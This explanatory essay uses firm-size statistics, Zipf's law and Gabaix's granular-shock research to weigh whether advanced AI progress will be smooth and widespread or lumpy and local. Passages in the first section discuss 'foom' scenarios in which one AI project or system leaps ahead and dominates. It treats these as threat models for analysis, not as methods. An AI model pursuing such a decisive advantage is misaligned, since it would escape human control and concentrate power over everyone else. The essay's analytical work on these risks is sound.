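# Smooth and lumpy technological change in economies of many firms, and what it suggests about advanced AI

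## What smooth and lumpy change mean

Technological change is smooth when it stays close to what its recent trend predicted, and lumpy when a few large innovations or events account for much of the total. Economists have written a great deal about which of the two is normal. Since the late 2000s, the question has also divided people who try to predict the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

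Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects rapid change once AI can replace almost all human workers. But he expects that change to spread across the world, among many AI systems of similar ability, because most of the value in innovation usually comes from many small innovations. Others who work on AI risk expect one project to find something big and leap far ahead of the others, a scenario called "local takeoff" or "foom". Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated it with Hanson on a blog they shared at the time. Their exchange is collected in a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. Hanson has not changed his mind since. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he wrote that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long.

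### Firms, innovations and productivity

Much of the evidence about lumpiness comes from statistics on ordinary businesses, in which everyday words have narrow meanings. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets standards for such statistics, uses "firm" informally to mean an enterprise. An enterprise is the smallest legal unit, or group of units, that makes its own decisions about finance and investment. An establishment is an enterprise, or part of one, at a single location. An industry is a group of establishments that do the same or similar work.

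Definitions of a firm vary, even within the U.S. Census Bureau. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page treats all domestic establishments under common ownership or control as one enterprise. Its *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Glossary* defines a firm more narrowly, as the commonly owned establishments in the same area and the same industry. A company with a bakery and a haulage depot in one town is a single enterprise but two firms under the glossary's definition.

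The OECD defines an innovation as a new or improved product or process that differs significantly from what the same firm had before, and that the firm has put on the market or into use. An idea in a laboratory notebook does not count until somebody uses it. A bakery innovates when it installs a type of oven its rivals have had for ten years, because the oven is new to that bakery. The OECD calls the spread of an innovation from firm to firm "diffusion".

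Productivity compares the quantity of goods and services that a business or a country produces with the quantity of inputs it uses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, sets out two main measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when a bakery buys a second oven and the same staff bake more bread, even if nobody there has learned anything new. Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this by comparing output with labour and capital together (and, for single industries, with energy, materials and services as well). The Bureau starts from a formula that the economist Robert Solow introduced in 1957:

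*Q* = *A* × *f*(*K*, *L*)

Here *Q* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and *A* the state of technology. TFP growth is the growth of *A*, and statisticians find it by subtraction:

growth of *A* = growth of *Q* − *w*<sub>K</sub> × growth of *K* − *w*<sub>L</sub> × growth of *L*

The weights *w* are the shares of capital and labour in the value of output, and add up to one. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital (with a share of 0.4) by 2.5 per cent and labour (0.6) by 1 per cent. The inputs account for 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 percentage points of that growth, which leaves TFP growth of 1.4 per cent.

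TFP growth is therefore the output growth that measured inputs don't explain. New technology raises TFP, but so do better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers and capital to more productive firms, so a sudden rise doesn't prove that there was a big invention. The calculation also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output.

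### Five questions in one word

The word "lumpy" covers at least five questions about progress, and different data bear on each.

1. Do a few innovations supply most of the total value? Economists look here at how unequal patents, papers or products are in worth.
2. Do the gains sit in a few firms or industries? A country might produce thousands of useful innovations a year and still owe most of its growth to its computer makers.
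3. Do innovations cluster in time? Company executives have something like this in mind when they call orders lumpy: as the reference page *Lumpiness* explains, some weeks of the quarter brought many orders and others few.
4. Does a measure of performance, such as the speed of the best locomotive, jump far above its trend? Such a jump is a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that arrived at once.
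5. Does one developer gain a long lead over all the others?

Hanson and Yudkowsky have at times argued from evidence about different items on this list. Hanson proposed to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy by counting citations, which show how much papers differ in influence. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of the board game Go and still played better than its predecessors, and he stressed the speed of the gain. That is evidence about performance on one task. A field could have an ordinary distribution of citations and still produce such jumps in performance, so neither man's evidence settles the other's question.

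In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson distinguishes the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks. Tasks are lumpy to the degree that one large system does many of them more efficiently than a collection of specialised systems. Task lumpiness affects how many suppliers of AI there will be, whatever the pace of invention.

### A thousand invented firms

A hypothetical economy shows how different technological change can look in a single firm and in the economy as a whole. It has 1,000 firms of equal size, each of which produces 1 unit a year at the start and uses the same labour and capital throughout. Once a decade, each firm finds a better way of working and its output immediately rises by 20 per cent. Progress within each firm is about as lumpy as it could be, since output stays flat for nine years out of ten and rises all at once in the other.

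If each firm leaps in a random year, independently of the others, about 100 firms leap in an average year, and in roughly 19 years out of 20 the number is between 80 and 120. National output then grows by 16 to 24 units a year, close to 2 per cent of its starting level, and reaches 1,200 after ten years. Someone with only the national figures would see an almost steady rise and might wrongly conclude that the typical firm improves a little every year.

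If all 1,000 firms instead leap in the same year, output stays at 1,000 for nine years and then jumps to 1,200. Each innovation is no bigger than before and still supplies a thousandth of the decade's gain, so only the timing has changed. In a real economy, a common cause such as a new power supply could make the innovations coincide.

The source of the gains can also change while the dates stay random. Suppose every firm's leap comes from adopting the same method, which one inventor devised. The national curve looks the same as in the first version, but all the growth comes from a single invention. Or suppose 999 firms keep making 1 unit each, while one adds 20 units a year through hundreds of small improvements. National output still grows by about 2 per cent a year, but at the end of the decade that one firm makes 201 of the country's 1,200 units.

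A measure can also jump when the innovations behind it were small and spread out. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements together raised the maximum yield of a nuclear device from zero to 22 kilotons, though each alone left it at zero. In the invented economy, this would happen if each firm had to perfect one part of a machine that runs only when all 1,000 parts work.

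| Version | A few innovations supply most of the gain | Gains sit in a few firms | Innovations cluster in time | The performance measure jumps | One firm leads for long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate leaps, random years | No | No | No | No | No |
| Separate leaps, same year | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| One method, adopted in random years | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| One firm, many small steps | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
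| Parts of one machine, finished in random years | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Three of the five versions give nearly the same national curve, so smooth national growth can come from one invention or a thousand, and from one successful firm or a thousand. An economist needs more evidence than smooth growth to conclude that there were no big inventions or no dominant firms.

### Fast but smooth, local but gradual

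Change is smooth when it follows its past trend, however fast that trend is. If an ability has doubled every month for years, next month's doubling is no surprise, even though the ability grows about 4,000-fold in a year. A quantity that stays constant for 99 years and then doubles overnight has grown by only about 0.7 per cent a year on average, but its growth is lumpy. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, similarly treats speed as how quickly AI improves and continuity as how little the improvement surprises people. Judging smoothness requires the right trend, because someone who extrapolated monthly doublings in a straight line would find every new month above it.

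Progress has sometimes been both fast and smooth. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a method for making images by computer. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 nearly photographic ones, but each paper improved only a little on the last and no project leapt ahead. For AI as a whole, the researcher Tom Davidson forecast about three years between systems able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and systems able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

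The usual vocabulary obscures the difference between smoothness and speed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used "slow takeoff" for a smooth path, and said that on such a path AI would have a larger impact on the world sooner. The essay *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* suggests that a smooth path might take less calendar time because useful AI systems would speed up AI research all along, whereas on a sharp path they would contribute little until near the end. Yudkowsky (2021) thought Christiano's wording misleading because "sooner" means sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the date of that arrival depends on the theory one holds. He said that slow-takeoff views usually put the large effects later when counted from 2021. His objection seems fair, and it is a good reason to give dates or durations when discussing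 speed.

Where change happens is separate from how fast or how smoothly it happens. Hanson's forecast is fast and worldwide. In the passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expects a transition of roughly a decade at some time in the next few centuries, after which the world economy may double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. Yudkowsky's scenario is fast and local. A local advantage can also come from gradual change. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* gives the example of rifles, which improved a little each decade but still gave the nations rich enough to manufacture them a large advantage over those that could not. And a sudden change can give no one an advantage, as when all 1,000 hypothetical firms leap in the same year.

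These distinctions affect how much warning people get and who ends up with power. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson supposes that human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it comes in a single lump, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year, which he thinks is high enough to justify acting early. If it comes in many small pieces, the wait will be perhaps 10 per cent longer or shorter than expected, and people will see it coming. Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, summarised him as expecting plenty of warning. That conclusion depends on progress being slow as well as smooth, since on Davidson's forecast the warning would last about three years. Smooth progress still lets developers find faults in one system before they build a slightly stronger one, whereas after a sudden jump they may have to get a very powerful system right at the first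 attempt. A long lead threatens the balance of power however the leader obtained it, and Hanson likens the fear of a few dominant AI systems to the old fear that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. If one system did dominate, keeping its values from drifting might be enough to protect everyone else. With many systems of similar ability, Hanson argues, the same protection would require strong global governance, which he does not expect soon.

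## How many firms and industries there are, and how unequal their sizes are

Real economies have far more firms than the thousand in the invented one, and the firms' sizes are far less equal. The United States had about 6.4 million firms with paid employees in 2022. About 89 per cent of them had fewer than 20 workers and 99.7 per cent had fewer than 500, according to the *2025 Small Business Profile* (2025) from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) puts the number of larger firms at 21,041. These firms employed 54 per cent of private-sector workers, or about 3,500 each on average, while the other firms averaged about ten. The larger firms also paid 61 per cent of private wages and earned 65 per cent of businesses' sales revenue.

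Jobs are concentrated even among the large firms. Certified EO's *How Many Businesses Are There in America*, a blog post based on Census tables from about 2019, reports that roughly 30 per cent of private-sector workers work at 1,112 firms with more than 10,000 employees each.

Most American businesses have no employees. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 30.4 million of these in 2023, most of them self-employed people, with total revenue of nearly $1.8 trillion. All US businesses took in $50.0 trillion that year, according to the Census Bureau (2025), so the businesses without employees were more than four-fifths of the total but had less than 4 per cent of the revenue.

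The number of employers depends on which firms are counted. For 2022, the Office of Advocacy reports 6.37 million employers with fewer than 500 workers, while another Census programme reports 5.53 million. Part of the gap probably comes from firms that pay wages at some point in the year but have no staff in March, when the Census Bureau takes its headcount. There were about 720,000 such firms in 1997. The proportions are nearly the same in both counts.

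The UK has a similar pattern. The Department for Business and Trade's *Business Population Estimates for the UK and Regions* (2024) counted about 5.5 million private businesses, roughly three-quarters of them without employees. About 8,000 had 250 or more employees, and these provided about two-fifths of private-sector jobs.

Industries also vary widely in size. The Census Bureau's *2023 County Business Patterns Now Available* (2025) covers nearly 1,000 of them, as defined by the standard North American Industry Classification System. The Office of Advocacy groups them into 19 sectors. The health care and social assistance sector employs about 21 million people, more than thirty times as many as utilities. Firms with fewer than 500 workers provide 81 per cent of the jobs in construction, but only 27 per cent in information (which includes publishing, telecoms and software) and 19 per cent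 in utilities.

### Power laws and Zipf's law

Economists often describe the sizes of firms with a power law. If *P*(*S* > *x*) is the share of firms whose size *S* is greater than *x*, then

*P*(*S* > *x*) = *a* × *x*<sup>−ζ</sup>

Here *a* is a constant, and the exponent ζ (the Greek letter zeta) determines how quickly firms become rarer as size increases. If ζ is 2, firms with more than 1,000 workers are a hundredth as common as firms with more than 100. If ζ is 1, they are a tenth as common. Zipf's law is the case where ζ is 1.

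Suppose a country has a million firms whose sizes follow Zipf's law, and the largest employs a million people. The second then employs 500,000, the third about 333,000, the tenth 100,000, the thousandth 1,000 and the last one person. Total employment is about 14.4 million, of which the largest firm has 7 per cent and the top 100 firms have 36 per cent. The 90 firms ranked from 11th to 100th employ about 2.3 million people, about as many as the 900,000 smallest firms combined.

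How unequal firm sizes are depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent were 2 and the smallest of a million firms again had one worker, the largest would employ only about 1,000 people, and the top 100 together would employ less than 1 per cent of all workers.

*U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) provides the best-known evidence for Zipf's law. Some earlier work had relied on Compustat, a database of fewer than 11,000 publicly traded companies with an average of 4,605 employees. Axtell instead used Census data on all 5.5 million US firms in 1997, including about 720,000 with no employees in March. He obtained a special tabulation in which each size class is three times as wide as the one before. Under Zipf's law, each class should hold roughly a third as many firms as the next smaller one, except among very small firms, where the ratio differs because firms have whole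 numbers of workers.

| Employees | Firms in 1997 | As a percentage of the next smaller class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,026,469 | – |
| 2–4 | 1,611,601 | 157 |
| 5–13 | 1,342,582 | 83 |
| 14–40 | 575,228 | 43 |
| 41–121 | 190,236 | 33 |
| 122–364 | 53,513 | 28 |
| 365–1,093 | 14,903 | 28 |
| 1,094–3,280 | 4,909 | 33 |
| 3,281–9,841 | 1,657 | 34 |
| 9,842–29,524 | 610 | 37 |
| 29,525–88,573 | 178 | 29 |
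| 88,574–265,720 | 48 | 27 |
| 265,721–797,161 | 6 | 13 |

For firms with 41 to about 265,000 workers, the percentages stay between 27 and 37, close to a third. The fit is poor among the smallest firms, because more firms have two to four workers than have one.

Axtell estimated the exponent by plotting the counts on logarithmic scales, where a power law forms a straight line, and measuring the slope. His preprint gives 1.008 for employees and 1.039 for revenue. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix 2011) cites the usual figure, 1.059 ± 0.054, as Axtell's result.

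Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, dispute the result. They used confidential Census records of every private non-farm firm with at least one employee, in five years between 1982 and 2012. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of firm size follows a bell curve, made the observed sizes more probable than a power law did, even among most groups of very large firms. The best-fitting power law for all firms had an exponent of about 0.6, which would imply some impossibly large companies. They also argue that a straight line on logarithmic scales is weak evidence for a power law, because a lognormal curve can look almost straight on those scales.

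A later version of their work, *Heavy Tailed, but not Zipf* (2021), finds a still better fit by multiplying a lognormal quantity by one that follows a power law. In the 2018 paper, Kondo and his co-authors suggest that these two quantities could be a firm's productivity and the demand for its products. On their evidence, which is better than Axtell's, Zipf's law is a useful approximation rather than an exact rule. But the dispute is about how extreme the inequality is, and on either curve giant firms are far more common than they would be if firm sizes themselves followed a bell curve.

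### What the largest firms sell

Gabaix compared the sales of the largest US firms in Compustat, leaving out oil companies, with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. On average, the sales of the top 50 firms were equal to 24 per cent of GDP, and those of the top 100 to 29 per cent, so the second 50 added only five percentage points. Given the figure for the top 50, Zipf's law implies about 28 per cent for the top 100, which is close to what Gabaix found.

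These percentages are not shares of GDP, because sales count some production more than once. Suppose a farmer sells grain to a miller for $40, the miller sells flour to a baker for $100, and the baker sells bread to the public for $180. Their sales total $320, but GDP is only $180, the value of the bread. A firm's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms, and its share of GDP is its value added divided by GDP. The baker's sales equal 100 per cent of GDP, but its value added is only $80, or 44 per cent.

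The same thing happens on a national scale. US businesses had receipts of $50.0 trillion in 2023, when GDP was about $28 trillion, so sales were about 1.8 times GDP. At that ratio, firms with sales worth 29 per cent of GDP would have about 16 per cent of all sales. Gabaix still compares sales with GDP because, under a result called Hulten's theorem, a firm's sales divided by GDP measure how much a rise in its productivity adds to the economy's total output.

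A single company can be much larger relative to a small country's economy. Nokia, the Finnish telephone maker, had worldwide sales of $37 billion in 2003, equal to 26 per cent of Finland's GDP. Gabaix calls this example extreme. Much of the money came from phones sold abroad, but the OECD estimated that Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's GDP growth in 2000.

South Korea's economy depends on a handful of business groups. Gabaix reports that Samsung and Hyundai together had sales equal to 22 per cent of Korean GDP and made 35 per cent of the country's exports. *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies* (di Giovanni and Levchenko, 2012) puts the sales of the ten largest groups in 2006 at 54 per cent of GDP. Samsung's sales were equal to 14 per cent of GDP, and those of its best-known company, Samsung Electronics, to 7 per cent. Counting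 a group's companies separately can therefore halve the apparent size of the largest firm.

Comparing a firm's sales with exports is fairer than comparing them with GDP, because trade statistics record the full sale price, just as company accounts do. Fonterra, a dairy company, had sales equal to 7 per cent of New Zealand's GDP, which is not a true share. Almost all of its sales were abroad, and they equalled 20 per cent of the country's exports. The next largest dairy producer in New Zealand was about 1 per cent of Fonterra's size. Di Giovanni and Levchenko found that sales are more concentrated in a few firms in smaller economies.

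### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, when everyone could work alone and trade with everyone else, and why large firms, which do so much of the selling, don't absorb the rest. Using a market has costs, since a buyer must find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract. A manager can avoid many of these costs by giving instructions to employees. But as managers take on more to organise, they make more mistakes and find it harder to put each worker and machine to its best use. Coase concluded that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm.

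Economists call each such choice "make or buy". A bakery can easily buy flour, because many mills sell the same product and a short contract covers it. It may prefer to employ its own drivers if deliveries have to change every morning depending on what it has baked. Hanson summarises the research as showing that firms do better to make things that need close coordination with their main decisions, or that are hard to describe in a contract. Otherwise, he says, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

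Economies of scale, where the cost per unit falls as output grows, also favour large firms. An electricity company has to build a network before it can serve its first customer, and each further customer spreads that cost. A builder saves less by working in fifty cities, since each house needs its own crew and materials. This probably explains much of why small firms have a larger share of jobs in construction than in utilities.

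Government rules can also make firms larger. Hanson mentions the fixed costs of regulation, and taxes that apply to trade between firms but not within them. The Office of Advocacy estimates that small businesses take in $265 of revenue for each dollar they spend on federal paperwork, and large ones $572, so the burden is about twice as heavy for small firms.

None of these forces sets a permanent limit on firm size. Coase expected inventions that make it cheaper to manage distant workers, such as the telephone, to enlarge firms. An invention that makes it cheaper to find and pay outside suppliers would make firms smaller.

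### Marx's prediction and the record

According to Hanson, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels predicted that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry, and that the monopolists would then merge into a few firms that ran everything.

According to the Office of Advocacy, the number of small US employers has risen every year since 2011, and the number of businesses without employees almost doubled between 1997 and 2022. Only about half of the new establishments with employees that opened between 1994 and 2022 survived five years, but the split of jobs between large and small firms changes slowly. Firms with 250 or more employees had 49.3 per cent of private jobs in 1993 and 52.2 per cent in 2001, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Entrepreneurship and the U.S. Economy*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2012) described average employment shares as stable for every size class from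 1992 to 2009.

The trend towards large firms is much stronger when measured by assets. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann used tax statistics on US corporations of every size and found that the largest 1 per cent held about 70 per cent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 per cent in the 2010s. The rise was strongest in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale trade afterwards.

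Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and the industries where it rose most also grew faster. Kwon and his co-authors interpret this as a sign of growing economies of scale. The pattern fits less well with the idea that monopolists were simply holding back output to raise prices. The result is also not quite what Marx predicted, because the top 1 per cent of American corporations now includes tens of thousands of companies.

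David Autor and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), offer a related explanation for the period since the early 1980s. New technology and global trade make it easier for customers to switch to the best supplier, so sales move towards each industry's most productive firms, which they call superstars. These firms spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages than other firms do. Autor and colleagues found that the share of income going to workers fell most in the industries where concentration rose most.

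Critics reply that national figures can mislead, because many people shop and hire locally. Suppose 100 towns of equal size each have one independent hardware shop, with a local monopoly and 1 per cent of national sales. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the business. The chain now has 50 per cent of national sales, but every customer can choose between two shops. In *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021), Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found this pattern of rising national and falling local concentration in many US industries between 1990 and 2014.

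The local finding is disputed. Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo, in *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration* (2025), used Census data on what individual stores sell and found that local concentration in retail rose almost in parallel with national concentration. Local concentration matters most for prices and customers' choices. National concentration is more relevant to how one company's innovations affect national output, and the critics accept that it has risen.

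Marx was right that large firms would become more important, but wrong that they would drive out the small ones. Nearly all firms are small, but a few large ones produce much of the output. Firms' separate technological leaps may therefore not average out as smoothly in a real economy as they did in the invented one.

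## When separate changes in many firms cancel out

The invented economy of 1,000 equal firms grew almost steadily because about the same number of firms leapt each year. Macroeconomists long assumed that real economies work the same way. *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?* (Yeh, 2021) cites Robert Lucas, who concluded in 1977 that shocks to single firms "wash out" in the national total. On that view, only events that hit many firms at once, such as a war or a rise in interest rates, can cause a boom or a recession. Gabaix showed in 2011 that the argument fails when a few firms are very large.

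### How much of the firms' volatility survives

Volatility here means the standard deviation of yearly growth. If growth averages 2 per cent and its volatility is 1 per cent, growth will be between 1 and 3 per cent in about two years out of three.

Gabaix begins with firms that buy nothing from one another. Firm *i* produces *S*<sub>i</sub>, and GDP, *Y*, is the sum of what all the firms produce. Each year a firm's growth differs from its normal rate by a random amount, its idiosyncratic shock. The shocks average zero, have the same standard deviation σ in every firm, and are independent of one another. The shock to GDP growth is then an average of the firms' shocks, weighted by their shares of output:

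shock to GDP growth = Σ (*S*<sub>i</sub> / *Y*) × shock to firm *i*

The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Multiplying a shock by a firm's share of output multiplies its variance by the square of that share. So the variance of GDP growth is σ² × Σ (*S*<sub>i</sub> / *Y*)², and its square root gives the volatility:

σ<sub>GDP</sub> = σ × *h*, where *h* = √( Σ (*S*<sub>i</sub> / *Y*)² )

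The number *h* is the economy's concentration index. It equals 1 if a single firm produces everything, because then there are no other firms' changes to cancel out its own. With *N* equal firms it is 1/√*N*, so having a hundred times as many firms makes GDP fluctuations ten times smaller.

The formula gives the same result as counting leaps in the invented economy. A firm that grows by 20 per cent in one year out of ten, and not at all in the others, has a volatility of 6 per cent. For 1,000 equal firms *h* is 3.2 per cent, and multiplying the two gives a national volatility of 0.19 per cent. National growth of 2 per cent should therefore stay between about 1.6 and 2.4 per cent in 19 years out of 20, which matches the count's range of 16 to 24 units a year.

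Gabaix uses a firm volatility of 12 per cent, which he measured from the yearly growth of sales per employee at the 100 largest US companies. With a million equal firms, *h* is 0.1 per cent and GDP volatility is only 0.012 per cent a year. He puts actual GDP volatility at around 1 per cent, and Yeh gives 2.4 per cent for the US over a longer history. If firms were equal and their shocks independent, nearly every recession would need a cause other than shocks to individual firms.

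### What a few giant firms change

Unequal firm sizes change the result because the formula squares each firm's share. In the earlier example of a country with a million firms whose sizes follow Zipf's law exactly, if output is proportional to employment, the largest firm has 7 per cent of the total, *h* is 8.9 per cent, and GDP volatility is about 1.1 per cent, some 90 times higher than with equal firms. The largest firm alone accounts for 61 per cent of the variance, and the top ten account for 94 per cent. The 900,000 smallest firms together employ more people than the largest one, but they account for only about 0.0005 per cent of the variance because their shocks cancel out.

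When Gabaix drew a million firm sizes at random from a Zipf distribution, the typical *h* was a little higher, at 12 per cent, which gives a GDP volatility of 1.4 per cent.

Adding firms to such an economy does little to reduce its volatility. Under Zipf's law, the largest of *N* firms is roughly *N* times as big as the smallest, and total output is roughly *N* × ln *N* times the smallest firm's output, where ln is the natural logarithm. The largest firm's share is therefore about 1/ln *N*, and *h* shrinks at the same slow rate. For a power law with exponent ζ between 1 and 2, volatility falls in proportion to 1/*N*<sup>1−1/ζ</sup>. When ζ is above 2, volatility follows the square-root rule and falls in proportion to 1/√*N*.

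| Firm sizes | Volatility is proportional to | Effect of going from 1,000 firms to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Zipf's law (exponent 1) | 1/ln *N* | Falls by half |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 1/*N*<sup>1/3</sup> | Falls to a tenth |
| Exponent above 2, or equal firms | 1/√*N* | Falls to about a thirtieth |

The dispute over whether firm sizes exactly follow Zipf's law matters little here. Gabaix points out that the argument needs only a large *h*, so a lognormal distribution with enough spread would give nearly the same volatility. An economist with the firms' accounts can calculate *h* without assuming any distribution.

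The argument depends on large firms being about as volatile as small ones. If Walmart were a collection of independent shops, doubling their number would make it steadier, just as adding firms steadies an economy. Gabaix assumes instead that new shops are hit by the same shocks as the rest of the company, because they share its managers, suppliers and computer systems. Later critics focused on this assumption.

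### Why sales are the right weights

Real firms buy from one another, so a shock to one affects what others can make. Tracing those effects through millions of supply contracts would be hopeless, but Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, makes it unnecessary for small shocks:

growth of TFP = Σ (sales of firm *i* / GDP) × productivity growth of firm *i*

The example of the farmer, miller and baker shows why the weights use sales and not value added. The miller pays $40 for grain and sells flour for $100, and GDP is $180. Suppose the miller learns to get 1 per cent more flour from the same grain, labour and machinery. The extra flour is worth $1, which is 1 per cent of the mill's sales, although its value added is only $60. GDP rises by $1, or 0.56 per cent, which equals the 1 per cent improvement multiplied by the ratio of the miller's sales to GDP (0.56).

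If all three become 1 per cent more productive, GDP rises by about 1.8 per cent, because the baker starts with more flour and also gets more bread out of each sack. This is also why the weights in Hulten's formula add up to more than one.

The formula can ignore who supplies whom because, in a competitive market, the price of each input equals its value to the people who use it. Inputs already go where they are worth most, so moving a little flour or labour to a different use after a small improvement gains almost nothing. The theorem requires both small shocks and an efficient economy, and neither condition holds exactly.

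Gabaix calculated an *h* of 5.3 per cent for the United States in 2008, using sales as weights. Multiplying this by 12 per cent gives a volatility of 0.63 per cent for TFP, about 50 times the result for a million equal firms. GDP should vary more than TFP, because people work more and firms use more capital when productivity is high. Gabaix multiplied by 2.6 to allow for this and got 1.7 per cent, close to the volatility of actual GDP.

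That match depends a good deal on the multiplier. The 2.6 is an average over three standard models, which give 1.5, 1.8 and 4.5, so the predicted volatility of GDP could range from about 1 to 2.9 per cent. The 0.63 per cent figure for TFP is more certain. Most other countries' economies should be more volatile, since the average *h* across countries is 22 per cent.

### The granular residual

Gabaix's calculation shows that shocks to large firms could move GDP noticeably. To find out whether they did, he constructed a yearly measure called the granular residual:

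granular residual = Σ (last year's sales of firm *i* / last year's GDP) × (productivity growth of firm *i* − average productivity growth)

The sum covers the 100 largest US firms in Compustat outside oil, energy and finance, and productivity is sales per employee. Subtracting these firms' average growth is meant to remove the effects of anything that happened to all of them at once.

Gabaix illustrates the logic with an economy in which one firm makes half of all output and a million tiny firms make the rest. GDP grows by 3 per cent in a year when the big firm grows by 6 per cent and the small firms hardly grow on average. If a common shock had raised every firm's growth by 3 per cent, the small firms must have had enough bad luck of their own to cancel it. That is practically impossible with a million independent firms, so the growth almost certainly came from the big firm.

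Using data from 1951 to 2008, Gabaix found that the residual for a given year and the two years before it explained about 35 per cent of the variation in growth in GDP per person, and 48 per cent when he compared each firm with others in its own industry. For TFP the figures were 24 and 34 per cent. He summarises these results as about a third. Oil price and monetary policy shocks, which economists usually blame for recessions, together explained 9 per cent.

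Gabaix also looked at particular years. In 1970 a strike closed General Motors for ten weeks. Its sales fell by 31 per cent and its employment by 13 per cent, and its sales per employee did about 20 per cent worse than those of its industry. Its sales in 1969 had equalled 2.5 per cent of GDP, so the strike directly lowered GDP by about 0.5 per cent. GDP growth that year was 3 percentage points below average. The strike therefore accounted for a sixth of the shortfall directly, and for about half if its effects on the rest of the economy tripled the loss, as his regressions suggest.

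Few of the other events on his list involve new technology. They include strikes at U.S. Steel and Ford and a price war among car makers in 1955. The list also includes IBM's excellent year in 1983, which Gabaix links to its new personal computer, and the success of Walmart's distribution system in 2002. In 1996 AT&T's measured productivity jumped without any new invention, because spinning off NCR and Lucent left it with far fewer employees and proportionally higher sales per head.

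Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Oil became much more expensive in 1974, which hurt General Motors more than most companies because its cars used so much fuel. The granular residual for that year is low, but the shock came from outside the firm, and Gabaix says that 1974 was probably not a year in which a large firm's own problems drove GDP. Subtracting an average removes a common shock only if the shock affects all the firms about equally. For this reason, Gabaix calls his results provisional.

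### Are large firms steadier?

In *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship*, Yeh (2025) tested the assumption that large firms are as volatile as small ones. Compustat covers only listed companies and includes their foreign sales, so Yeh used confidential Census records of all US employers. He found that volatility declines steeply as firms grow. The firms with the most weight in the formula therefore have the smallest shocks. In a simulated economy with the measured relationship, shocks to individual firms could explain 15 per cent of US fluctuations, compared with about 35 per cent when all firms had a volatility of 12 per cent.

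The published abstract calls the 15 per cent a lower bound, whereas Yeh's 2021 summary called it the most that such shocks could explain. An earlier version, *Are firm-level idiosyncratic shocks important for U.S. aggregate volatility?*, gives a maximum of 16 per cent and suggests that large firms are steady because their customers are less sensitive to price. When a large firm becomes more productive and can charge less, its sales therefore change less than a small firm's would.

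Larger firms tend to grow more steadily, but the rate at which volatility falls with size can differ between small and large firms. If firms were made up of equal, independent units, a firm ten times as large would be about three times as steady. Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi (2025), in *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth*, found almost exactly this among the smallest French manufacturers, using tax and survey records for 2000 to 2019. They sorted firms by sales into as many as 1,000 groups and measured how widely growth rates varied within each group. Above roughly €350,000 in annual sales, volatility barely fell with size, and a firm ten times as large was only about 10 to 17 per cent steadier.

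This weakens Yeh's objection, since the formula depends almost entirely on the largest firms. If an economist fits one straight line to firms of every size, the many small firms can make the largest look steadier than they are. But the French study covers only manufacturing, and its €350,000 threshold is illustrative. It also measures size by sales, while Yeh's US evidence uses employment. To settle the question, someone would have to look for the same flattening in the US records.

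Studies of other countries generally find a larger role for big firms. Leung, Karasik and Tomlin (2016), in *Firm-specific Shocks and Aggregate Fluctuations in the Canadian Manufacturing Sector*, attribute between 23 and 46 per cent of the yearly variation in the output of Canadian manufacturing industries to shocks at individual firms. They found a share of 13 to 37 per cent for investment and no clear result for employment. They also report that di Giovanni, Levchenko and Isabelle Méjean (2014) attribute 80 per cent of the variation in the total sales of French firms between 1992 and 2007 to such shocks.

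The French figure may be so high partly because of how the three economists defined a common shock. They used the average growth of all firms, while Gabaix used that of other large firms. If a slump abroad hurts big exporters but not small shops, the average growth of all firms barely changes, so the exporters' losses are counted as separate shocks to single firms. For the United States, a figure between Yeh's 15 per cent and Gabaix's third seems reasonable. This would mean that shocks to single firms have a visible effect on GDP, but most of its fluctuations have other causes.

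### What kind of shock

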